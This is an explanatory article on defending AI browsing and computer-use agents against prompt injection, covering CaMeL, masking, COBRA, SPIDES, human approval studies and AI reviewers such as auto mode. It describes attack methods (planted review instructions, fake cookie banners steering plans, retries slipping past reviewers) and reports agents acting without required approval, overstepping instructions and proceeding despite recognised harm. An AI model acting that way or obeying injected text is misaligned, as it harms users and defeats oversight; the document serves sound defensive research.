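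The division alone doesn't protect the values that the privileged model passes on. The tenant's agent may have to find the landlord's account number in the mailbox. The privileged model can then order a payment to $VAR3 without reading it, but a malicious email can still determine which account number it holds. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check on such values. Willison explains that it converts the user's request into steps in a Python-like language, then checks that each step passes data only to the right places.

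FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines the two models with labels. It hides data from the planning model only if reading the data would make the conversation's label stricter. The quarantined model can also answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source because an attacker can influence only one bit, although that bit is enough to approve a payment if the question is whether to pay.

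FIDES needs tools whose results carry labels. A mail tool can supply them because a message's headers list its sender and recipients. But a shop's page can show the shop's text, strangers' reviews and the user's card details, all from one origin and with nothing to tell them apart.

### Hiding what strangers wrote

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent look at the page but replaces everything outsiders wrote with named placeholders, such as "review". To learn something about a review, the agent sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer, which can be yes or no, a number, a date, or one of a fixed set of options. An instruction to visit another site doesn't fit any of these types.

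The researchers tested masking against strengthened versions of WASP's attacks, which plant malicious instructions in GitLab issues. They disguised the issues better and changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the malicious text. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the model's instructions and 0% with masking. The test had only 12 attack goals, but the 0% result doesn't depend on the sample, because masking keeps the attacker's text from ever reaching the agent that acts.

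Masking preserved the agent's performance on ten custom-built sites, although tasks typically cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. On GitLab, some tasks failed because they required free text, such as a contributor's name. These tasks succeeded when the quarantined model was allowed to return text that the user had approved.

An attacker can still supply a false answer of the permitted type. In one example, a user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it asks whether each project in turn is "dotfiles" and acts on the first yes. If an attacker's project produces a false yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. The damage would be greater if the false answer determined who received a payment.

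### Plans with branches

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and can't rely on finding placeholders. In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, a planning model writes the whole plan before the agent looks at the screen, with branches for different things the screen might show. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the result determines which branch runs. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of a plan typically went unused.

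Text on the screen can't add a step to the plan, but an attacker can still influence which existing steps run, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Nearly every browsing plan has a branch for dismissing cookie notices. When the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the quarantined model reported a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it, which was a valid step in the plan, and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped attacks that used simple banners but not those that used banners able to disguise their code. A second model that checked the first couldn't reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones without disrupting legitimate tasks.

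COBRA, which Zingrillo and colleagues presented in October 2026, keeps the branching plan but limits what each branch may do. Before the agent sees any page, COBRA assigns each branch the sites it may contact and, where it has a map of the site, the requests and values it may send. These permissions expire when the plan moves to another branch. Attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 setups (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA and in none against COBRA. COBRA wrongly blocked four of 138 legitimate runs.

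The protection is much weaker on sites without a map. In WASP, COBRA without maps blocked all five attacks that tried to reach another site, but all 14 that misused the permitted site succeeded. Planning without seeing the screen also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 184 of 361 desktop tasks when it worked in the usual way, but only 140 when it did both the planning and the reading in COBRA.

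COBRA also has trouble when the user wants the agent to rely on a value it finds. In 11 test tasks that lacked an important value, COBRA stopped to ask for it. When a simulated user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 of the tasks. When the user instead told it to use the record on file, it completed none. The first case is like the tenant typing in the landlord's account number, and the second is like the tenant telling the agent to use the one in the lease.

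### SPIDES on a shop page

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues built, lets the agent read anything on a page, but what the agent reads restricts what it can do next without approval. The system doesn't hide outside text permanently or fix the plan beforehand.

The site's operator puts the labels in the page's code. One attribute marks an element as trusted or untrusted, and another lists the origins that may receive its content. An element without a label inherits one from the element around it. SPIDES also keeps a context label, which combines the labels of everything the agent has read. At the start of a task, the context is labeled trusted and public.

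Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a product called Aurora Buds, and the product page has three pieces of text:

| Text on the page | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aurora Buds, £79.00" | Trusted | Anyone | The text |
| A five-star review telling agents to email an attacker | Untrusted | Anyone | [var_2] |
| The user's saved card, ending in 4471 | Trusted | The user and shop.com | [var_3] |

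SPIDES replaces text with a variable if reading it would make the context label stricter. The agent can have a quarantined model summarise the review and pass the summary to the user without reading either. It can also ask to see a variable's text. If it opens the saved card, the context's permitted readers narrow from anyone to just the user and shop.com. If it opens the review, the context becomes untrusted. The context label never becomes less strict, so the agent can't undo either change by moving to another page.

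Before each action, SPIDES checks two rules:

- **Trusted action:** neither the context nor the data going into the action is untrusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the site receiving the data is a permitted reader of both the context and any variables in the action.

SPIDES can't determine what a click will do, so it treats any click, form submission or page visit on a site where the user may have an account as potentially consequential and requires it to satisfy the trusted-action rule. Typing without submitting only sends data, so satisfying either rule is enough. The same is true of any action on a site where the user has no account. If an action fails the test, SPIDES asks the user.

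On the shop page, the rules have these results:

| What the agent has read | What it tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The product and the saved card | Click "Buy" | Allowed |
| The product and the saved card | Type the card details into another site the user trusts | Allowed |
| The product and the review | Click "Buy" | Needs approval |
| The review and the saved card | Type the card details into the attacker's site | Needs approval |
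| The review and the saved card | Type the card details into the shop's own review box | Allowed |
| The review and the saved card | Click "Post" to publish them | Needs approval |

Under SPIDES, clicking "Buy" needs the user's approval once the agent has read a stranger's text. If no outsider has influenced the decision, the agent can type the user's card details into another trusted site, because SPIDES treats this as what the user wanted. This avoids a prompt whenever a task legitimately moves private data, but it doesn't protect against the model's own mistakes.

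The last two rows show how SPIDES stopped the disclosure that SOPGuard had missed in all 25 runs on an imitation social network. The agent could type the private email address into the public profile, because both were on the same site, but it couldn't click "Save changes" without approval.

For this protection, SPIDES assumes that a site does nothing consequential while someone is only typing, but many shared documents save and display each keystroke. If a malicious comment hijacked an agent in such a document, the agent could type private text from the same site into it, and other people could read that text before the agent clicked anything. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, which is that a reader label names a whole site and can't distinguish between its users.

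### The MicroNet test

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked imitation websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a search engine and a social network. They wrote 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and ran each one five times with each of five models: the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Fifty of the attacks planted instructions, and the researchers assumed that the model controlling the browser would follow any that reached it. The other six planted false data that the task relied on, and for these the researchers used the models' actual responses. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the five models.

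| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

Masking stopped every planted instruction, but the six attacks that used false data succeeded 43% to 63% of the time. Zverev and colleagues also tested a stricter version of masking that let the quarantined model return free text but hid it from the agent. Like SPIDES, that version blocked every attack, but SPIDES completed more tasks with every model.

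GPT-5.6 Sol's task completion rate was about five percentage points lower with SPIDES than with no defence. Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose from 58.2% without SPIDES to 67.1% with it. Its provider's safety filters had blocked some tasks because they involved passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES kept some of that material from reaching the main model. Running the agent with SPIDES cost $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly twice as much as running it without a defence.

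The zero differs in kind from the zeros that Anthropic reports for its newest models, because a better attacker might defeat those models, but persuasive text can't change a label. It still depends on correct labels, though, and the researchers labelled the sites themselves. The result shows that the software applied its rules properly, and the completion rates show that an agent can still get work done under those rules.

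It also depends on the person who answers the prompts. SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Someone who delegated ten tasks a day would get about 18 prompts from SPIDES. SOPGuard asks less often partly because it allows many of the attacks. When the researchers had each defence ask often enough to give the same protection, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or masking at every limit up to eight approvals per task.

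The researchers simulated an ideal approver, who accepted every request during ordinary tasks and refused every request that an attacker had influenced. A real user would have to tell these requests apart from what the approval prompt shows. After the agent has read the reviews, the purchase the user wanted and one a review suggested may both appear as a click on "Buy".

### Who labels the pages

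SPIDES needs websites to label their own content, and they may have little reason to do it honestly. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) records a discussion of this problem among browser and web developers. One participant pointed out that a publisher who wanted to keep agents away would mark all its articles untrusted and all its advertisements trusted, and concluded that "Incentives don't align." Another objected that a browser can't tell a legitimate site's honest hints from a malicious site's false ones.

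SPIDES deals with malicious sites by ignoring the labels on any site that isn't on the user's list of trusted origins and treating everything there as untrusted and public. That doesn't protect against the publisher, whose site many users would list. An advertisement written directly into a listed site's page and marked "trusted" could influence a purchase without triggering a prompt.

Missing labels are a more immediate problem, because SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a listed site as trusted and public. If a user listed a webmail site that had no labels, SPIDES would treat strangers' emails as trusted and the user's own messages as open to anyone. Zverev and colleagues suggest that users could start their lists from public databases of reputable sites. But a reputable site may not have labelled its pages, so the list should include only sites that have.

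Labelling may not take much work. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. But SPIDES also needs reader labels, so someone must decide which other sites may receive each kind of private data.

WebMCP's hint for untrusted content can't replace data tracking, because it applies to a tool's output, not to parts of a page, and it doesn't block anything. Chrome for Developers recommends instructing the agent's model to recognise the hint, which again leaves the decision to the model.

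Software could write integrity labels for sites that don't provide them. Prismata, by Villa, Tan and colleagues, infers them from a page's structure. Nikolić and colleagues gave a model the page's code with all the text removed, so that an attacker's words couldn't influence the labelling. The model missed no kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. One miss can let attacks succeed. When the researchers deliberately left the malicious issue descriptions in WASP unmasked, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%. Neither method determines who may read private data.

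Desktop programs are further from having labels than web pages are. SPIDES takes labels from the code of web pages, and a mail program or spreadsheet has no such code for an operator to annotate. A computer-use agent that works from screenshots therefore can't use SPIDES in its current form.

### Whether the list of trusted sites is another allowlist

Like an egress allowlist, the list of trusted origins in SPIDES requires someone to name sites in advance, but the agent can still visit sites that aren't on it. The list has to cover the sites where the user has accounts rather than the sites the task needs. Users can find out where they have accounts, for instance from a password manager, but they can't know in advance which letting agencies a search will turn up.

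Masking depends more heavily on an allowlist. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the owner of every site the agent visits is honest, and they suggest using masking only on trusted domains, with weaker defences for unknown pages. Their guarantee therefore wouldn't cover most of the agency websites an agent would visit when searching for a flat.

SPIDES handles the early part of that search well. Everything on an agency's site is untrusted, so the context becomes untrusted once the agent reads the listings. But the agent has read nothing private, so the permitted-flow rule lets it keep clicking and searching on other unlisted sites without approval. The first approval prompts would probably come when the agent returns to the search engine. If the user has a Google account, Google is on the list, and every click there needs a trusted context. Using a search engine where the user has no account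 would avoid these prompts.

When the agent fills in an application form, SPIDES sensibly prompts the user for approval before the agent enters the salary. The prompt appears because the agent had to read the form, which makes its context untrusted, and because the agency isn't a permitted reader of the user's payslip. As with SOPGuard's prompt, the user can't tell from it whether the agency is honest.

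A site missing from SPIDES's list is harder to notice than one missing from an egress allowlist. When an administrator leaves a site off the allowlist, the page doesn't load. When a user leaves one off SPIDES's list, everything appears to work, but SPIDES treats the user's private data there as public and doesn't require a trusted context for clicks on the site. A user could easily make this mistake when an agency asks applicants to create an account. To avoid it, the user would have to add the agency to the list, which lets an operator the user knows nothing about mark its own text as trusted.

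For the expense claim, the list is short and stable: the mail provider, the file storage and the expense system. If all three labelled their pages correctly, a malicious receipt couldn't make the agent change the reimbursement account without the employee's approval. But the amounts also come from receipts that outsiders wrote, so the trusted-action rule requires the employee's approval before the agent files any claim based on them, even if the receipts are genuine.

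## Approving each action: people and automated checks

An allowlist approves a destination once. An agent on a permitted site with a working login can then do whatever the account allows, so a person or an automated check has to decide whether each click, message or payment should go ahead. The other measures also depend on user input or supervision. SPIDES can detect that a stranger's review influenced a purchase, but it can't determine whether the user wants the purchase, so it prompts the user. SOPGuard shows the user two origins and waits for a response, COBRA prompts for a missing account number, and Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision when a task needs all three risky properties.

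### Zero trust

Network security specialists reached a similar conclusion before browsing agents existed. A traditional company network checked people and devices at its edge, then let them reach a broad range of systems inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move around freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline from the US standards institute NIST, sets out the alternative, in which "network location alone does not imply trust". A decision point evaluates each request for a resource, and an enforcement point in front of the resource allows or blocks the request. These checks apply to software as well as people, and each gets only the privileges the task needs.

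The guideline compares the older model to an airport, where passengers pass one security check and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the check closer to whatever it protects. An agent in a logged-in browser is already in the trusted area because the user has logged in. Requiring approval for each action adds a check just before the agent acts, such as when it is about to click a payment button.

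Zero trust mainly involves checking who is making a request and whether their device is in good order. A hijacked agent passes both checks because it has the right user, the right computer and a valid session. Approving an agent's action therefore also requires checking it against what the user asked for. Rose and colleagues expect most companies to combine zero trust with network perimeters, and their guideline does not call for removing the perimeters.

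Three kinds of decider are available: a rule fixed in advance, the user, and a second AI model. Browsers with agents use all three.

### Fixed rules

Fixed rules are most reliable when ordinary code can recognise what they cover. Parker explains that Chrome checks sites against a list of sensitive ones, such as those that handle banking or medical information, and asks the user before the agent opens one. Text on a page cannot override this check. But someone has to compile the list, and an agent can do plenty of harm on sites that nobody would think to include.

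Anthropic instead lists actions that Claude in Chrome may not take, whatever permissions the user has given: making purchases, creating accounts, handling sensitive card or identity data, trading investments, and permanently deleting emails and files. Anthropic says Claude also may not carry out instructions it finds in emails or web pages. So Claude can find a flight, but the user has to buy it, and Claude shouldn't upload a passport to a letting agency. The list doesn't cover the expense claim, because filing a claim isn't a purchase and no item mentions changing the bank account that receives a reimbursement.

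Applying a fixed list like this still takes judgement, such as recognising that a click will complete a purchase or that an idea came from a web page and not from the user. If a model makes these judgements, the list is only as reliable as the model.

Auto mode, Anthropic's system for reviewing actions automatically, has "hard denies" under which the reviewing model should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The model therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, but it still has to detect when an action would send data out.

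Fixed rules don't work for actions that are right only in some cases. An agent that arranges viewings has to send messages, so it couldn't do its task under a rule against sending them.

### When browsers ask the user

Chrome prompts the user for permission before it signs in to a site with a saved password. Parker adds that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment, message or other consequential action, and either request permission or leave the last step to the user. In Google's example, the agent puts a T-shirt in the cart and stops at the payment page. The user can follow the agent's steps in a log and take over at any time.

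According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, ChatGPT's browsing agent asks the user to confirm high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain sites. In the Atlas browser, these sites included those of financial institutions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. Watch mode addresses the risk that the user walks away, but it doesn't stop a user who is watching from approving actions too readily.

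*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way for users to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, or to approve or deny what the agent did there. The agent opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed approval to do so. OpenAI may not have counted reading mail as a high-impact action, but an agent has to read mail before it can leak it. OpenAI has since replaced agent mode with ChatGPT Work, which asks before bookings and payments, according to the software vendor Spur.

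In its newer side panel, Claude in Chrome by default asks for approval only when its automatic review determines that approval is needed. Users can instead have it ask before every action, or choose "Skip all approvals", which turns off both the questions and the review. However, Claude doesn't always ask when a setting says approval is required. When Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from their request.

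Confirmations are weakest when the agent itself decides when to ask. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where a fact on another screen, such as a different page or a separate email, made an action harmful. The agents often recognised the harm but went ahead anyway, and they rarely told the user. Code or a separate model should therefore decide when to ask for confirmation.

### How well people review actions

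In August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous action. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

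Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being watched, and the command was meant to look dangerous. The test setting is a less likely explanation for the decline over a session than for the average, because it stayed the same throughout.

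In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That proves little by itself, since most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval. But many users also arrange not to see the prompts at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

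Commands are hard to read, so prompts about everyday actions might work better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the US who worked outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport, with a plain-language prompt describing each action. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

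People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. A higher rate was to be expected, because the prompts were readable, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Some of the overreach was fairly welcome. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

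In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the people who saw all 18 actions. The result doesn't support the idea that people approve carelessly because they get too many prompts, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

The content of a prompt seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The file name is ordinary and the recipient is correct, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

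The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, with one of four prompt designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
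| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect brought a further gain, but this might be due to chance because the study had only 20 people per design. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two designs.

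Better prompts take longer to read. SPIDES would need about 18 approvals for ten tasks, so someone running ten tasks a day would spend about five minutes reading the short descriptions or ten minutes reading the full statements. That is tolerable, but few people would spend 33 seconds on each click if they had to approve every click while browsing. In real use, far fewer than half of requests would be malicious, so people would have much less reason to keep reading.

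### Approving plans and batches

People seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach to the work, and Anthropic didn't test whether they notice dangerous steps in plans.

A plan that a browsing agent writes before it opens any page contains no text from attackers, but it also lacks details that the agent has yet to find or write. If the agent is searching for a flat, for example, the plan can't name the agencies it will contact or include the messages it will send them. Approving the plan therefore approves only the general approach, before the risky details are decided.

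Standing rules have a similar weakness. Yan asked a third group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 67% of the overreach that reached them. Overall, this group blocked 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups. Yan describes a gap between having a preference and committing to it.

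Reviewing a finished batch is more promising for some tasks. In the expense claim, the employee could check one complete draft, with every amount next to its receipt and the reimbursement account at the top, instead of approving forty clicks. Hossain and colleagues' findings favour this, because the draft shows the combined effect of everything the agent did. Batch review works only if nothing irreversible happens first. A person can check a draft claim, a full shopping cart or an unsent message before it takes effect, but an attacker's page may send out the text an agent types into it before anyone reviews it.

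### When the approved action isn't the one that runs

An informed approval also fails if the software then does something else. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) studied this in Claude Code without any attacker. In one test, the user had approved an exact command that saves a set of changes to a project's history. The project contained a common kind of script that runs before each save and adds every edited file. The agent ran the approved command, and in 9 of 20 runs the script added a file that the user hadn't meant to include. Wang set up the project to make this possible, so the rate doesn't predict how often it happens elsewhere.

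Wang also built a digital token that ties an approval to one agent, one session and one exact command. The token stopped one agent from using an approval given to another. It made no significant difference to the problem with the script, because the command still matched the approval exactly even though its effects were different.

A user may approve a browser agent's click on "Buy", and the page may then change the price or move the button before the click lands. The harness can catch this by comparing the page with the approved version just before the click, or by attaching the approval to the network request, as CELLMATE's method would allow. Neither check covers what the shop's server does with the order, such as starting a subscription.

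Refusals can also be ambiguous, because a refusal blocks one action and leaves the agent to infer what else the user would object to. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit.

### A second model as reviewer

Since people tire, Google and Anthropic also have a second model review the agent's actions. Both companies keep web content away from it.

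Google calls its reviewer the User Alignment Critic. After Gemini's planning model proposes an action, the Critic checks whether it serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if not. Parker explains that the Critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't feed it instructions directly. The planning model receives the reason for a veto and tries again. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.

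Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a fuller account of a similar design:

1. When Claude reads a file or web page, a separate scanner looks for injected instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.
2. When Claude proposes an action, fixed rules immediately allow the low-risk kinds, such as reading files or editing them within the project.
3. A fast filter checks everything else. It answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
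4. If the filter blocks the action, the reviewing model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step, and may allow it.
5. If the model still blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over the decisions.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not the files and pages that Claude read. If a file tells Claude to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", that instruction can't influence the reviewing model, which never receives it. The model can still detect that Claude is about to send passwords to a stranger and that the user never asked for this. Anthropic also removes Claude's explanations, because a hijacked or overeager agent could use them to argue that the user had already agreed.

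This design suits coding agents better than browsing agents. A reviewer who knows the language can usually tell what a command does by reading it, but needs a description of what a click will do. If that description comes from the button's label, the owner of a malicious page wrote it. Parker doesn't specify what the Critic's metadata includes. The isolation is most useful when the browser itself can supply the facts, such as the site's address or the text the agent is about to submit.

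### How often the reviewing model is wrong

In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen, and this rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. In earlier tests, from March 2026, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions.

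With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, if a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the model would treat the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes systems, though its later study suggests that such review is uncommon.

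Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the system for two weeks. After Anthropic made changes in response, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

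Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions in most of its apps. Many people who never write code therefore rely on a reviewer whose published error rates mostly cover coding and come from Anthropic, which sells it. Auto mode brought attack success rates close to zero in Anthropic's own browser tests and to zero in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, but those tests did not measure whether the reviewer notices when an agent exceeds its instructions.

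An independent study of that second problem, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found much higher error rates. The researchers tested the reviewing models in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. When the researchers changed the request to say that the agent could delete only the user's own files, the reviewer blocked the same action.

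| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These figures come from repeated decisions on recorded actions. During the original tasks, the reviewers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. Stronger models didn't reliably help, because in 132 of the 143 out-of-scope cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke. The benchmark left these rules out deliberately, so the study doesn't contradict Anthropic's 89%, which concerned obviously dangerous commands. It shows that reviewers do much worse when an action is wrong only because of what the user meant.

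Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits included, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

The study also tested the effect of withholding content from the reviewer. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in something the agent read earlier. Reviewers that were told the limits missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without that earlier material and 4% with it. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that adding such material together with Claude's explanations made its reviewer worse. The two results are compatible because the extra material in Yang and colleagues' tests helped only when the limits were explicit. That material also contained no text from an attacker. To give the reviewer context while still keeping page content away from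 it, a browser could try passing it only a few checked facts, such as the recipient's name or the total.

Requests to browsing agents are often just as incomplete. Someone who asks for help to "find a flat and arrange viewings" hasn't said which personal details the agencies may have. Adding one sentence, such as "give them my name and phone number, but not my income or passport", gives both the agent and its reviewer a limit to apply. Nobody has measured how much this helps on the web. A hurried user might leave out some limits, whereas Yang and colleagues had a complete set because they derived theirs from the correct answers.

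Tenten reports that in OpenAI's own safety test for computer use, OpenAI's Sol model showed unintended behaviour 22.0% of the time without a reviewer and 4.3% with OpenAI's Auto-review. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%. Auto-review therefore reduced unintended behaviour by about four-fifths for Sol but only a quarter for Astra.

### Combining the error rates

A reviewer only has to catch attacks that have already succeeded in making the agent propose a harmful action. If 1 attack in 1,000 does so, 10,000 attacks would produce ten harmful proposals. People who miss 86.4% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, would let through about 8.6, while a model that misses 11% would let through 1.1. If people then reviewed the actions the model had allowed and missed the same share as before, about 0.95 would remain.

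This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent, but Anthropic's figures suggest that they aren't. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. If people's errors were unrelated to the model's, testers should have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused only 6. The commands that the model missed were evidently harder for people too. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

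The agent's errors and the reviewer's are probably linked as well. The ten harmful proposals come from attacks that were good enough to convince a capable model, so they aren't a random sample. The story that convinced the model may also convince the user, who reads the same page. A reviewer that never receives the page avoids the story, but an attacker can choose an action that looks ordinary without it, such as a rent payment of the right amount to the wrong account. OpenAI's results fit this pattern, since the lapses that remain in a better agent seem harder for a reviewer to catch, although those tests didn't measure attacks specifically.

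Retries make a hijacked agent more likely to get past the reviewer. After a block, auto mode lets the agent try another way, which is sensible if the agent hasn't been hijacked. After three blocks in a row, the decision passes to the user. If each of a hijacked agent's three attempts had an independent 11% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one would succeed about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89^3), and about three of the ten proposals would get through instead of one.

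The miss rate depends on the kind of action. If the harmful proposals resembled the ambiguous ones in Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Code's reviewer would let through four to seven of the ten when the user hadn't stated any limits, and about one when the user had.
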